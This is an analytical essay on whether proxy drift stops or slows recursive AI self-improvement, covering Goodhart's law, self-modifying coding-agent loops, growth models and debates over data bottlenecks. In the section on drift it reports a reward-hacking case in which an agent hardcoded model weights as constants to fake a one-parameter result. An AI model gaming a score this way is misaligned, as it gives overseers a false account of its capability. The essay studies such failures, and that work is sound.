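# Proxy drift in recursive self-improvement: does it stop the loop or only slow it?

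## What is proxy drift, and what separates a cap from a tax?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which then does the same. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop that leading AI companies already use their own best models to build the next ones. Most of the experts expected this practice to grow, but some foresaw rapid progress towards very advanced systems and others a plateau much earlier.

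Part of that disagreement is about measurement. An AI system that improves itself uses a test to choose which changes to keep. The test stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly. For example, the score on a few hundred programming problems might stand in for general programming skill. If repeated selection on the score makes the two diverge, the score keeps rising while the skill improves less and less, or stops improving. This widening gap is proxy drift. Sceptics of recursive self-improvement think that drift must bring real progress to a halt, while their opponents think it only slows progress.

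### How a self-improvement loop works

A self-improvement loop repeats four steps. The system proposes a change to itself or its successor, such as a new tool, a rewritten instruction or a different way of training. It then tests the changed version. An automatic procedure called the gate compares the result with the old version's result and accepts or rejects the change. The loop then restarts from the version that passed, so each accepted change helps produce the next proposal.

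Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built such a loop around a coding agent, meaning a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The loop ran for 80 iterations. In each one, the program picked an earlier agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its own code, and the resulting agent then took the benchmark. The underlying language model never changed. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing code repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gate was loose, since every agent that could still edit code entered the archive and its score affected only how often it became a parent. A successor system, *Hyperagents* (2026), also allows changes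 to the procedure that generates the proposals, which Zhang and colleagues had fixed by hand.

Other gates are stricter. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose gate tests each candidate on "held-in" tasks, which the loop uses for its own development, and on separate tasks kept out of the loop. The gate also limits cost. One candidate scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the existing version. Both versions scored 1.000 on the separate tasks, so those tasks could not have shown a gain. The candidate cost 2.02 times as much to run as the existing version, which exceeded the limit of 1.5 times, so the gate rejected it.

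In principle, a system could demand proof instead of test results. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, set out in *Goedel Machines*, rewrites part of its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepted that some useful rewrites have no proof, but this didn't worry him, since people could not do much about such rewrites either. In practice, proofs about real AI systems are hardly ever found. Zhang and colleagues, who borrowed the name of Schmidhuber's machine but dropped the proof requirement, say it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, a tool for running tests, which seems an obvious improvement to a coding agent, may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another. Even in principle, a system that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov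 and colleagues, 2026) shows.

Working loops rely on tests, so a great deal depends on what a test score measures. Zhang and colleagues openly state their "key assumption" that a higher benchmark score "indicates better coding capabilities, and hence better ability to self-modify and self-improve". This assumes both that the score reflects coding ability and that better coding ability makes an agent better at improving itself. The second assumption matters as much as the first, because each round only helps the next if the skill the benchmark measures is also the skill of improving agents.

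*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds throughout that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. It ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and reports that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with higher-ranked evaluators.

### Goodhart's law and the terms of the dispute

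Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart for his work on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, who quote both versions, take science as an example. Nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist, so institutions count citations, and researchers then have a reason to chase citations. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind such failures, and a self-improvement loop is open to all of them:

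- **Regressional.** Every inexact score contains some error, so whoever picks the top scorers also picks the luckiest errors. No choice of inexact measure avoids this.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the system into territory where score and goal no longer go together as they did in the range where people first compared them.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the score without acting on what lies behind it, as when a teacher alters the grades.
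- **Adversarial.** A second party with aims of its own exploits the measure.

In a self-improvement loop, the proxy is the score the gate uses to accept or reject changes. It stands for real capability, meaning performance on the tasks people care about, including tasks nobody has turned into a test. Proxy drift is the widening gap between gains in the proxy and gains in real capability as the loop keeps selecting for the proxy.

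Nobody can observe real capability as a whole, so researchers can detect drift only by comparing different measures of it. They usually compare the loop's own benchmark with a held-out test, which played no part in choosing which changes to keep. Transfer is the extent to which a gain on one test also appears on held-out tests or in real work. If a loop gains ten points on its own benchmark and four on a held-out test of similar difficulty, transfer is poor, and drift is a likely reason.

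The crudest route to drift is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. *Infinity Machine* gives a clear example from a task called AdderBoard, where fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) earn a better score. Progress had stalled at six parameters. The next session "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by turning four of the weights into constants in the Python code, which improved the score a great deal without making the model any simpler.

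Much of the debate concerns two remedies, refresh and grounding. A refresh replaces or extends the proxy so that it tracks real capability again. It can use new questions, harder tasks or, as Moser and colleagues recommend, an occasional re-examination with a larger time budget than the gate uses in each round. Grounding scores the system by real-world results, such as running time, a laboratory measurement or sales, instead of a constructed test.

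Drift differs from saturation in that the proxy's score keeps moving but becomes a worse measure of what it stands for, while a saturated score stops moving. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states as a theorem that gains on a test with a maximum score must shrink towards zero. Removing the maximum would not be enough to keep a fixed test useful. The same paper argues that endless optimisation against a static set of tests ends in overfitting, where the system fits those tests and little else, unless someone keeps producing more complex ones.

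### A small model of the dispute

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that a search amounts to recursive self-improvement only when its criterion tracks genuine capability and the gains feed back into further search. A criterion can track capability more or less closely, and the arithmetic below shows how much the closeness matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published result.

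Let each round of the loop add s points to the proxy, and let ρ (rho) be the share of those points that reflects real improvement. The real gain per round is then ρ × s. Throughout, s is 10 and the scale has no maximum, so the proxy cannot saturate.

Suppose first that ρ stays at 0.8. Each round adds 10 points to the score and 8 to real capability. The gap widens by 2 points every round, so this is drift by the definition above. After 50 rounds, real capability has gained 400 points, and the score overstates that gain by 100. This kind of drift is a tax because it wastes part of each round's effort but lets real capability keep growing.

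Now suppose that ρ starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a fifth every round. The real gains are 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.1 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 40. After 100 rounds the score is 1,000, but real capability is still below 40. Drift is a cap in this case because it holds total real gain below a fixed limit, however long the loop runs. Faster computers would only bring the loop close to 40 sooner.

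A falling ρ caps total real gain only if it approaches zero fast enough for the sum of the gains over all rounds to stay finite. If ρ falls to 0.1 and stays there, the loop gains one real point every round indefinitely. If ρ is 0.8 divided by the round number (0.8, 0.4, 0.27, 0.2), it approaches zero, but total real gain still passes 40 in round 83 and keeps growing, very slowly, without limit.

Next, add a refresh to the capped loop. After every five rounds the developers stop, build a new test and restore ρ to 0.8, which costs them two rounds of time. The five working rounds yield 26.9 real points and the full cycle lasts seven, so real gain averages about 3.8 a round and continues. The cap has become a tax again, though a heavier one than before. (Stopping after four rounds would do slightly better, at 3.9.)

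| Real gain after | 2 rounds | 7 rounds | 35 rounds | 70 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ stays at 0.8 | 16 | 56 | 280 | 560 |
| ρ shrinks by a fifth each round | 14.4 | 31.6 | just under 40 | just under 40 |
| The same, with a refresh after every five rounds | 14.4 | 26.9 | 134 | 269 |

The early columns show how a short experiment could mislead. After two rounds, the three loops are hard to tell apart. After seven, the loop that paused for a refresh is behind the one that is about to stall, so an experiment that ended there would rank those two in the wrong order.

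The share ρ can also turn negative, so that accepted changes raise the score but reduce real capability. If ρ starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.2 each round, real capability peaks at 20 points after the fourth round. By the end of the ninth it is back at zero, with the score at 90, and from then on the system is worse than it was at the outset. This can happen even when the gate applies its rule without error. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score and lowers true performance. Knowing when to stop becomes valuable here, because a loop that runs too long destroys the early gains, whereas in the capped case it only wastes money.

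The mathematics of Goodhart's law includes similar cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the effect benign when the proxy stops being informative but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak when the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong when the goal falls to its minimum. The benign case corresponds to a tax, the weak case to a cap, and the strong case to a fall in capability, but only loosely, because their definitions describe a single selection that grows ever stricter, with no successive rounds and no refresh. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies a similar distinction to the training of AI systems.

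### The same distinction when improvement feeds on itself

In the small model a better system is no better at improving itself; every round adds 10 points to the score whatever has gone before. The prospect of an intelligence explosion rests on the opposite idea, that each improvement makes the next one come faster. A standard growth equation allows for this. Let A be the level of capability and t time:

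dA/dt = (1 − τ)A^φ

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly current capability speeds up further progress, and τ (tau) is the share of research effort lost to drift.

Eth and Davidson (2025) explain what the exponent means in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They ask what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so only software could improve. Better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips run more automated researchers. But progress also gets harder because researchers find the easy improvements first.

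In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite in month 8. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

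Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r: how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Above 1, growth accelerates; at 1 it is exponential; below 1 it fizzles. The exponent follows directly. If software grows as cumulative research to the power r, and AI systems add research in proportion to the software they run on, then φ = 2 − 1/r (with a suitable choice of time unit). At r = 0.7 the exponent is about 0.57 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At r = 3 it is about 1.67 and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Both percentages agree with Eth and Davidson's own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same threshold at 1 in a more general model, where the strength of the feedback can change as capability grows. (A fizzle is not a cap, incidentally. With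 a constant exponent below 1, growth slows down for ever and still has no ceiling.)

Drift with a constant τ slows such a loop's growth by the same proportion at every moment. The loop passes through the same levels of capability in the same order, but takes 1/(1 − τ) times as long to reach each one. The refreshed loop above kept 3.8 real points out of a possible 10, a waste rate of about 0.6. With τ = 0.6, growth takes 2.5 times as long. In the toy example, 60 worthless papers in every 100 would delay the explosion from month 8 to month 20 but not prevent it. Similarly, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that more computing power, money or researchers can speed up growth without changing whether the loop sustains itself.

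A rising τ can change that. If the useful share of papers halves with each doubling of efficiency, the second doubling takes 3 months instead of 1.5 and the third takes 4.5, so the explosive example now has the same doubling times as the fizzling one. The example stays explosive only if the useful share keeps more than three quarters of its value through each doubling. In the equation, a useful share that falls in proportion to A^(−k) lowers the exponent from φ to φ − k. By the definitions this is still a tax, because growth has no ceiling, but it can stop the loop from accelerating.

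Drift stops growth outright only if τ approaches 1 so quickly that the loop's total useful effort over all future time is finite. Suppose the useful share starts at 100% and halves every year, whatever the state of the system. The total useful work is then equivalent to 1.44 years without drift, so a loop that grows exponentially or more slowly can never pass the level it would have reached in that time without drift. The explosive loop would still grow towards infinity, because it needs only 8 months of useful work to do so and would complete them in about 11 months. Eth and Davidson point out that physical limits would stop it short of infinity. It therefore matters whether drift builds up with time or with capability, since a fast loop can grow explosively before drift that builds up with time stops it.

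Drift may also inflate the estimates of r. Eth and Davidson put r at very roughly 1 to 4. For image recognition, they cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They count software as doubled when its practical value for AI research has doubled, which excludes drift. But the data behind the estimate may include it, since they record how much computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance on a test. If each measured doubling were worth only 0.7 of a real one, 1.4 would become 0.98, just under the threshold. A constant rate of waste matters here because the wasted work adds to the cumulative effort that makes the next idea harder to find, whereas worthless papers in the toy example only used up time.

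Cunningham and colleagues suggest that drift could also limit AI's usefulness in the wider economy without slowing the loop. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. The loop depends only on the narrow ones. If better algorithms add less and less to broad capability, AI research can accelerate while useful work elsewhere does not. By their rough calibration, the loop does not currently sustain itself in any case. It would do so if one extra unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, raised research productivity by 15%. They estimate about 9%, based on self-reports that they think overstate the gain, and they think the figure is rising.

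### What someone would have to measure

The first quantity is how fast ρ falls. Comparing gains on the loop's own test with gains on a held-out test estimates ρ at one moment, but a first-round value of 0.8 is compatible with every case above. The comparison has to run over many rounds, enough to show whether ρ levels off above zero. The held-out test's results also must not influence which changes survive, or the test is no longer held out.

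The example loop averages 3.8 real points a round when each refresh takes up two rounds, and would average 1.8 if each took up ten. If each new test restored ρ to only four fifths of its previous starting value, the cap would return, at about 134 points.

The last quantity, probably the most important in the long run, is how fast the number of rounds needed for a refresh grows relative to capability. Harder tests for stronger systems may take longer to build. Suppose the first refresh takes two rounds and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. After ten cycles the loop has gained 269 real points in 2,096 rounds, or 0.13 a round. Total gain still has no fixed limit, so this is not a cap in the strict sense, but each further 27 points takes nearly twice as long as the last. If the improved system instead builds the new tests itself, and its speed keeps pace with the difficulty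 of the job, each refresh still takes two rounds and the tax never rises.

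## Why do sceptics expect an isolated loop to stall?

A system that builds its own tests needs a way to tell whether they are good. This is easy for a sorting program, because a computer can check that the list is in order, but much harder for running a company. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, argues that an AI system confined to a data centre could not make that judgement, so a self-improvement loop cut off from the world would drift. The essay opens with a warning about its own "bombastic claims".

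The essay responds to a popular forecast, best known from the scenario *AI 2027*, that AI systems will take over AI research and within about a year produce superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at every kind of mental work. In this forecast, almost all of the process could happen inside data centres, with the rest of the economy playing little part until the end.

### Reed's premises and conclusion

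The argument has four premises:

1. Skill at most tasks comes only from practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each example, cannot make up for this, because for most tasks suitable examples do not exist.
4. Simulation cannot make up for it either. An isolated system cannot judge success at tasks it does not yet understand, and some of the necessary information comes into being only when people trade.

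Reed concludes that for most work outside coding, the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. An isolated system that improved itself against benchmarks "would only appear to be approaching superintelligence".

Reed's claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. He denies that automated AI research would *quickly* lead to *general* superintelligence. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, and he thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. He also exempts coding, where the internet contains the programs themselves as well as discussion of them. In a footnote, he extends the exemption to some marketing, communications and legal work, in which an AI company can be its own customer.

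Only part of the argument concerns drift. In the small model above, missing data keeps s, the gain in score per round, low. A loop with nothing to practise on doesn't improve, and an accurate score shows that it doesn't. Bad judgement lowers ρ, the share of that gain that is real. The premises about practice, absent data and sample efficiency all concern s. The claim that an isolated system cannot judge its own success is about drift, and so concerns ρ. The point about trade concerns both, since customers' choices could serve as practice material and as a score.

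### Does skill need practice?

Reed's main evidence is how uneven AI systems are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, and he thinks the mix of training data explains most of this. He also points out that companies now add skills using reinforcement-learning environments, where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. At Mechanize, which supplies these environments, one engineer spends a week on each to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. If skills spread easily from one task to another, nobody would need to fix failures one by one.

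The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the same inference in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he argued would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. But a company that sells a model this year has good reason to teach it Excel, whatever it expects from next year's model. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer teach it again. He accepted this for browsers and similar tools but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

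Taken strictly, the premise is false, because models have gained skills that nobody trained them for. Reed himself quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that "we used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale", meaning bigger models trained on more text got better at many things at once. More recently, companies have trained models on maths and coding puzzles whose answers can be checked automatically. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), reports that these models spontaneously learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that a small synthetic dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its maths and reasoning.

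But these gains all appeared in text-based work, much of which has answers a program can check. They give little evidence about how models would do at negotiation or factory management. Lambert also describes the last gain as a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. Reed's premise still holds as a matter of degree: the less a task resembles what a model has practised, the less of the model's skill carries over.

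### Missing data or slow learners?

Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. He compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. A language model can write persuasive advice on the board game Dominion because its training rewarded advice that looks good, but this does not necessarily make it better at winning. Greater sample efficiency helps a learner get more out of each example, but it doesn't help when the examples contain nothing about how to do the work.

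Reed says Patel holds a similar view, but they disagree about sample efficiency. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, says the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. In the December essay, Patel says robotics is fundamentally "not a hardware or data problem", because people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training. If so, a learner as good as a human would need far less data, which greatly weakens Reed's point about zero.

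The two agree that the learning has to happen on the job. Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one model do different jobs across the economy, learn from them and pool the results, so that the model in effect learns every job at once. Patel thinks this might make the model superintelligent quite rapidly, even with no further progress in algorithms. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. By December Patel estimated that this would take another 5 to 10 years, and expected the ability to arrive in steps that competitors could copy.

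Reed also credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who objects to treating an AI laboratory as "a black box separate from the world". In a footnote, Reed adds Bradley's point that the tasks people need done may change as AI spreads. Even a company's perfect data on today's jobs would then go out of date, and its tests would stop matching real work whether or not a loop had optimised against them.

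The most serious objection to this argument is that automated researchers could invent an excellent learning algorithm inside the data centre and leave it to learn everything else once it was deployed outside, so they would not need to master every job beforehand. Reed replies that they could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without testing both on a varied set of real problems.

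*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses this question by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. So researchers could develop an algorithm on one group of digital tasks and hold out very different ones to test how well it learns them. The held-out tasks could include the game World of Warcraft, an obscure government IT system and a few real-world jobs.

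This answers much of Reed's objection. To compare two learners you need problems with checkable results, but they don't have to be the problems you ultimately care about. However, most digital tasks run fast, can be restarted after a failure, and usually have a clear winner, and real work often lacks these features. An algorithm selected on such tasks might depend on them, which would be an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Forethought's other example is that human brains evolved for hunting and can also do string theory. But evolution tested brains in the physical world and the ability carried over to abstract problems, whereas an algorithm from a data centre has to carry over from abstract problems to physical ones. Robot control is a better precedent, although the robots still needed their own training data.

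### How long would it take to collect the data?

Even an AI that learns very well needs data to learn from. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give an AI system about 300 years of experience of every job within four months. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most work within a year of the explosion in AI research.

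However, recording a thousand people in every occupation is itself a large operation in the outside world. Proposing it therefore means accepting much of Reed's conclusion, and the remaining dispute is about how long the loop would need contact with the outside world. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He says that collecting enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use the data would fail, and that such delays would add several years to the process.

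AI companies already buy and build a lot of what they lack. They spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models, according to Forethought. Forethought's Tom Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". But the scarcity of experts limits what money can buy. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, said that only a limited number of top specialists in attacking AI systems are available to hire. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Reed accepts that a company like Anthropic could build its own factories and fit the workers with cameras and motion sensors. In that case, the speed of self-improvement would depend on how fast the company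 could build up its own part of the real economy.

Other firms may also refuse to share what they know. Forethought gives the example of three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's annual profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls the one scarce ingredient. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, down from $2. Each company would therefore prefer to be the one that holds out, and the deal that is best for all three together may never happen. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts would usually solve this problem, because each company's data would train an AI system that works only for that company, so its competitors would gain nothing.

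### Can an isolated system judge its own progress?

Reed gives the hypothetical example of Claude 8 inventing a training method meant to make Claude 9 better at winning the US presidency, and asks how Claude 8 could find out whether the method works with only a presidential benchmark. Any benchmark for such a task is a rough proxy, so it is open to drift.

His evidence comes from SWE-bench, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. But SWE-bench tests coding, the field he exempts. If drift matters there, the exemption is weaker than he suggests. Alternatively, coding ability may have improved a great deal despite such an unreliable grader, in which case unreliable graders in other fields might slow progress without stopping it.

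Forethought answers that making a hard problem and checking its solution is generally easier than solving it, so a system can write useful tests for a better successor. This works well in mathematics, where a model can produce many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. It doesn't work for winning the presidency, because a plausible campaign plan and a successful one may look the same until the votes are counted.

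Reed's further argument, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative, comes from economics. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that a planner without markets could not work out the best use of resources, because there would be no real prices to calculate with. Friedrich Hayek later stressed that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that prices bring it together. Reed argues that an AI system in a data centre similarly cannot simulate how a market will receive a new product, because buyers reveal their preferences only when they choose, so the data "just don't exist anywhere yet".

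On Reed's account, no amount of recording would reveal a choice that nobody has made yet. This is a stronger claim than the familiar point about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but rarely write down. Luke Drago, for example, notes that tacit knowledge is hard to get into training data and that central planners have often failed to capture it. But a company could collect part of it with enough cameras and interviews, because that knowledge already exists.

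That holds for some tasks and not for others. Reed doubts that an isolated data centre could cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. Only the last of these depends mainly on what customers and competitors choose. For a drug or a drone, most of the missing information is physical, and a laboratory or a test range could supply it without a market. (Reed says himself that a drone designer needs to see the first prototypes crash.)

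Even where choices do matter, a simulation can be partly right. Companies forecast demand before they launch a product, and the forecasts are often wrong but better than nothing. The loop stalls only if ρ falls quickly towards zero. His main illustration is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks, and his plans are useless within five minutes of play. That is a good example of drift in an isolated planner, but it doesn't show how quickly ρ falls for a system that can also play millions of practice games.

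### Is AI research itself exempt?

AI research is largely writing code and running experiments on computers, so if coding is exempt, the loop that matters most for an intelligence explosion may be too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. Forethought adds that an AI company has complete access to the real setting where its automated researchers work. When they do something badly, the company can study the failure and build new training for it right away.

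Reed went further than in the essay when he told Transformer that AI research also takes real-world experience. His examples were research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth trying), coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He also expects automated researchers to be weakest at inventing new paradigms. Forethought agrees that there is much less data on research taste than on coding, and thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

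The exemption itself also has a problem. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but whether a new model is better in general depends on how it performs at everything people use it for, and most of that happens outside the data centre. An isolated loop could therefore become very good at producing systems that are good at coding and AI research, but with less and less information about their other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar split between narrow and broad capabilities, and bad measurement would be an additional cause of it.

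Patel doubts that the plan would get even that far. It relies on automated researchers to discover how to learn efficiently from experience, a problem that has defeated human researchers for the better part of a century, when they can't themselves learn as well as a child. Forethought replies that AI could match human researchers overall while remaining worse at some things. It would have many more copies, faster thinking and wider knowledge to set against its poor sample efficiency. (Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever takes in.)

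Forethought accepts that this weakness would be a handicap, which it calls a paradigm tax. AI systems understand today's techniques because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. A technique newly invented by an AI system has no such material, so later systems will understand it less well until someone generates the material or finds a better way to learn.

A handicap of the same size at every step would not stop progress from accelerating, just as the constant waste rate in the growth equation above would not. In Forethought's example, AI takes six months instead of four to get from human level to somewhat superhuman, and then a month and a half instead of one to reach superintelligence. For the second step to take as long as the first, the handicap would have to grow from 1.5 times to 6 times. Forethought expects roughly the same handicap at each step,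 which is plausible when the cause is a lack of human writing, since every new technique starts without any. This is less obviously true of drift, because the handicap grows if each generation finds it harder than the last to judge its successor.

### Self-improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert's view falls between Reed's and Forethought's. He thinks that self-improvement is real but loses efficiency. In his 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he says that a runaway process requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and no efficiency is lost. He expects friction to undermine all of these conditions. Models would become central to AI development, but in hindsight progress would seem "more linear than exponential".

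One source of friction is drift. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error on a set of test texts, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to its users. The best human researchers balance many measures. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model at other tasks. Lambert's 2025 essay had already argued that the popular benchmarks were not really held out, because AI companies paid up to millions of dollars for training data that looked practically identical to the test questions, even though they did not train on the questions themselves.

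The other frictions are unrelated to bad measurement. Large computing budgets have to get through company politics, and each extra agent adds less than the last, because similar models come up with similar ideas and still depend on a few good researchers to direct them. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that says the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If a tenth of the work has to go through one person, even 10,000 agents cannot make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

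A limit of this kind applies to speed. Research that goes at most ten times as fast as before still adds something every month, so the total keeps growing. On Lambert's view, then, the loop slows down and has a maximum speed, which rules out an explosion but leaves room for very large changes. The argument is weakest in assuming that the slow tenth stays slow, because the limit rises if AI systems take over the directing as well. Lambert answers that models will struggle to direct thousands of agents too, but this is a forecast about their abilities and could turn out wrong.

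### A cap inside the data centre, a tax outside it

Reed writes about speed and never claims that an isolated loop has a fixed limit, but his premises imply one. If a data centre cannot produce new information about the outside world, its stock of that information is fixed once it is isolated. More thinking can make better use of the stock but cannot add to it, so total real gain has a fixed limit for every skill that depends on that information. Mathematics and much of coding are exempt because their results can be checked inside the data centre.

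Releasing the system into the economy removes the ceiling on its gains. In the small model, the capped loop never gains more than 40 real points in total while isolated. If each round takes a week, and the refresh after every five rounds means releasing the system and collecting results from real customers for ten weeks, each 15-week cycle adds 26.9 real points, or 1.8 a week.

Now suppose that automation makes the research almost instantaneous. The isolated loop reaches 40 points at once and stays there. The deployed loop still waits ten weeks for its customers in every cycle, so it gains 2.7 points a week. Amdahl's law again limits the speedup, here to 1.5 times the earlier rate, but the gains continue indefinitely. For deployed systems, then, Reed's argument supports something close to Lambert's steady progress.

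The waiting time may not shrink much. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political resistance among the things that slow deployment, and adds that people are too quick to assume competition will remove these obstacles.

But the system could learn more from each period of deployment than from the last. If it does twice as many kinds of work each time and learns twice as much from them, the gains per cycle go from 26.9 points to 53.8 and then 107.6, even though each cycle still takes ten weeks. This is the explosion Patel describes, and it is compatible with everything Reed says about isolated systems. How far it could go depends on how well doing many things at once can replace time. A thousand copies can try a thousand sales pitches in a week, but they cannot learn in a week how a ten-year business strategy turns out.

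## Is drift mathematically unavoidable?

Reed's argument depends on a data centre lacking certain information. Several mathematical papers examine more generally whether a loop would drift even with all the relevant information, because it must use a test as a proxy for the goal. Their theorems show that drift can happen under quite ordinary conditions, and that no automatic gate can rule it out for every possible change. They do not show that a typical loop must drift, and they give almost no information about how fast it would.

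### Can a gate always be right?

Moser and colleagues treat each version of an agent as a computer program, and the gate as another program that must always stop and answer "accept" or "reject". They prove (Theorem 1) that no gate can be both sound, meaning it never accepts a change that isn't a real improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

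The proof uses a very simple goal. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current version of the agent prints 0, so it scores 0. Now suppose someone claims to have a sound and complete gate. An opponent can answer with a candidate that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the question of whether this very candidate should replace the current version.
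2. If the gate accepts, it prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it prints 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no better than the current version, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1 and would have been a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject, so it cannot be both sound and complete. The candidate must pass its own code to the gate, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

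The proof extends beyond the toy goal of printing 1 to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs do. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's verdict to make that verdict wrong. They also prove that even a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains one, must sometimes fail.

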